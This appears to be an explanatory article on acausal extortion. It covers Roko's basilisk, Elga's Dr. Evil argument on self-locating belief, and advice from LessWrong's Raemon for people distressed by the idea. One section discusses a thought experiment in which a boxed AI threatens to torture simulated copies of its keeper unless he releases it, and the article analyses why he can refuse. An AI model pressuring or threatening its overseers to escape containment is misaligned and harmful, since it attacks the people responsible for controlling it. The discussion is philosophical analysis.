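*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, says the site seems to have reached a consensus that acausal extortion doesn't work on people, but argues that the reasons for it are inconclusive. Nobody has a proof covering every imaginable agent. But such a threat works only if all four conditions hold, and a gap in the case against it doesn't show that any of them does.

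### An AI system that claims to be simulating its listener

In another thought experiment from LessWrong, an AI system confined to a box talks to its keeper, Dave, through a text terminal. It says that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him, put them in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture those who refuse to release it. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

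This differs from acausal extortion because the AI actually makes the threat. Dave knows what it demands, nobody else is demanding the opposite, and it can respond to what he does. But he doesn't know whether it can carry out the threat, or whether it would.

The philosopher Adam Elga had already studied a similar threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the Moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false messages. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that it will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

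To defend the equal probabilities, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga claims that when Al wakes up, he should think the probability of heads is

- 10% before he learns anything more;
- 10% if he learns that he is Al;
- 10% if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

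Together these claims imply that "Al and heads" is one ninth as likely as "Al and tails" and one ninth as likely as "duplicate and tails". The two possibilities with tails are therefore equally likely, at 45% each. "Al and heads" then has a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads", so Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

The last claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a version in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin. Some critics call this circular because it holds only if one already accepts equal probabilities. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

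Elga was uneasy about his conclusion too. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all with experiences like his own and all due to be tortured if they surrendered. With 100 such brains and one duplicate, he would have 100 chances in 102 of being a brain that would be tortured for surrendering. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could have made millions of brains. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

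Dave has better reasons to refuse than Dr. Evil does. The Defense Force always tells the truth, whereas Dave has only the word of an AI system that wants to get out. The AI knows him through a text terminal, so it probably lacks the information to copy his mind, and a confined computer is unlikely to be able to run millions of copies. If Dave can't check whether the copies exist, the AI could bluff just as effectively. Once he has refused, torturing copies won't get the AI out of the box, and he can switch it off.

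One version of the story rules out bluffing by specifying that the AI is trustworthy. If Dave believes it, follows CDT, accepts Elga's principle and cares only about himself, he lets the AI out for the same reason that Dr. Evil surrenders. (The earlier calculation for a simulated target came out differently because she cared about the real target's money, and the blackmailer wasn't threatening to hurt the simulation.)

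But an AI system that could reproduce Dave's thinking could also predict his answer. If he would refuse and switch it off, the threat would gain it nothing. A policy of refusing therefore protects him and any copies, unless the AI makes the threat anyway. He would then have to weigh the copies' suffering against the danger to everyone else of releasing a system that uses torture to get its way. He will find it easier to refuse if he decides to before the conversation begins.

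### Advice for people who find the idea distressing

About once a month, according to Raemon, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is frightened of acausal extortion. Explanations rarely end the worry, because the person soon thinks of a special case that the explanation didn't cover. Raemon suspects that many of these users are in a loop of anxiety that further thinking strengthens, and that their goal should be to move on rather than to understand the subject completely. Even if the danger were real in some rare case, going over it again wouldn't make anyone safer.

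Raemon recommends finding something else interesting to think about, getting enough sleep and exercise, eating well and spending time with friends. Someone who struggles to exercise could start with a ten-minute walk. It may also help to ask a friend to take the worry seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person or by video, with the aim of leaving it behind afterwards.

Raemon suggests that people with intrusive, persistent thoughts about acausal extortion see a therapist and ask a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. Raemon guesses that one of these conditions is a factor for more than 30% of people who have worried about acausal extortion for over a month. A reader adds that a therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

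Raemon describes all of this advice as first guesses, because Raemon hasn't seen anyone go from being very worried to not being worried. But Raemon knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously as an idea, aren't worried about extortion, and mostly get on with their daily lives.
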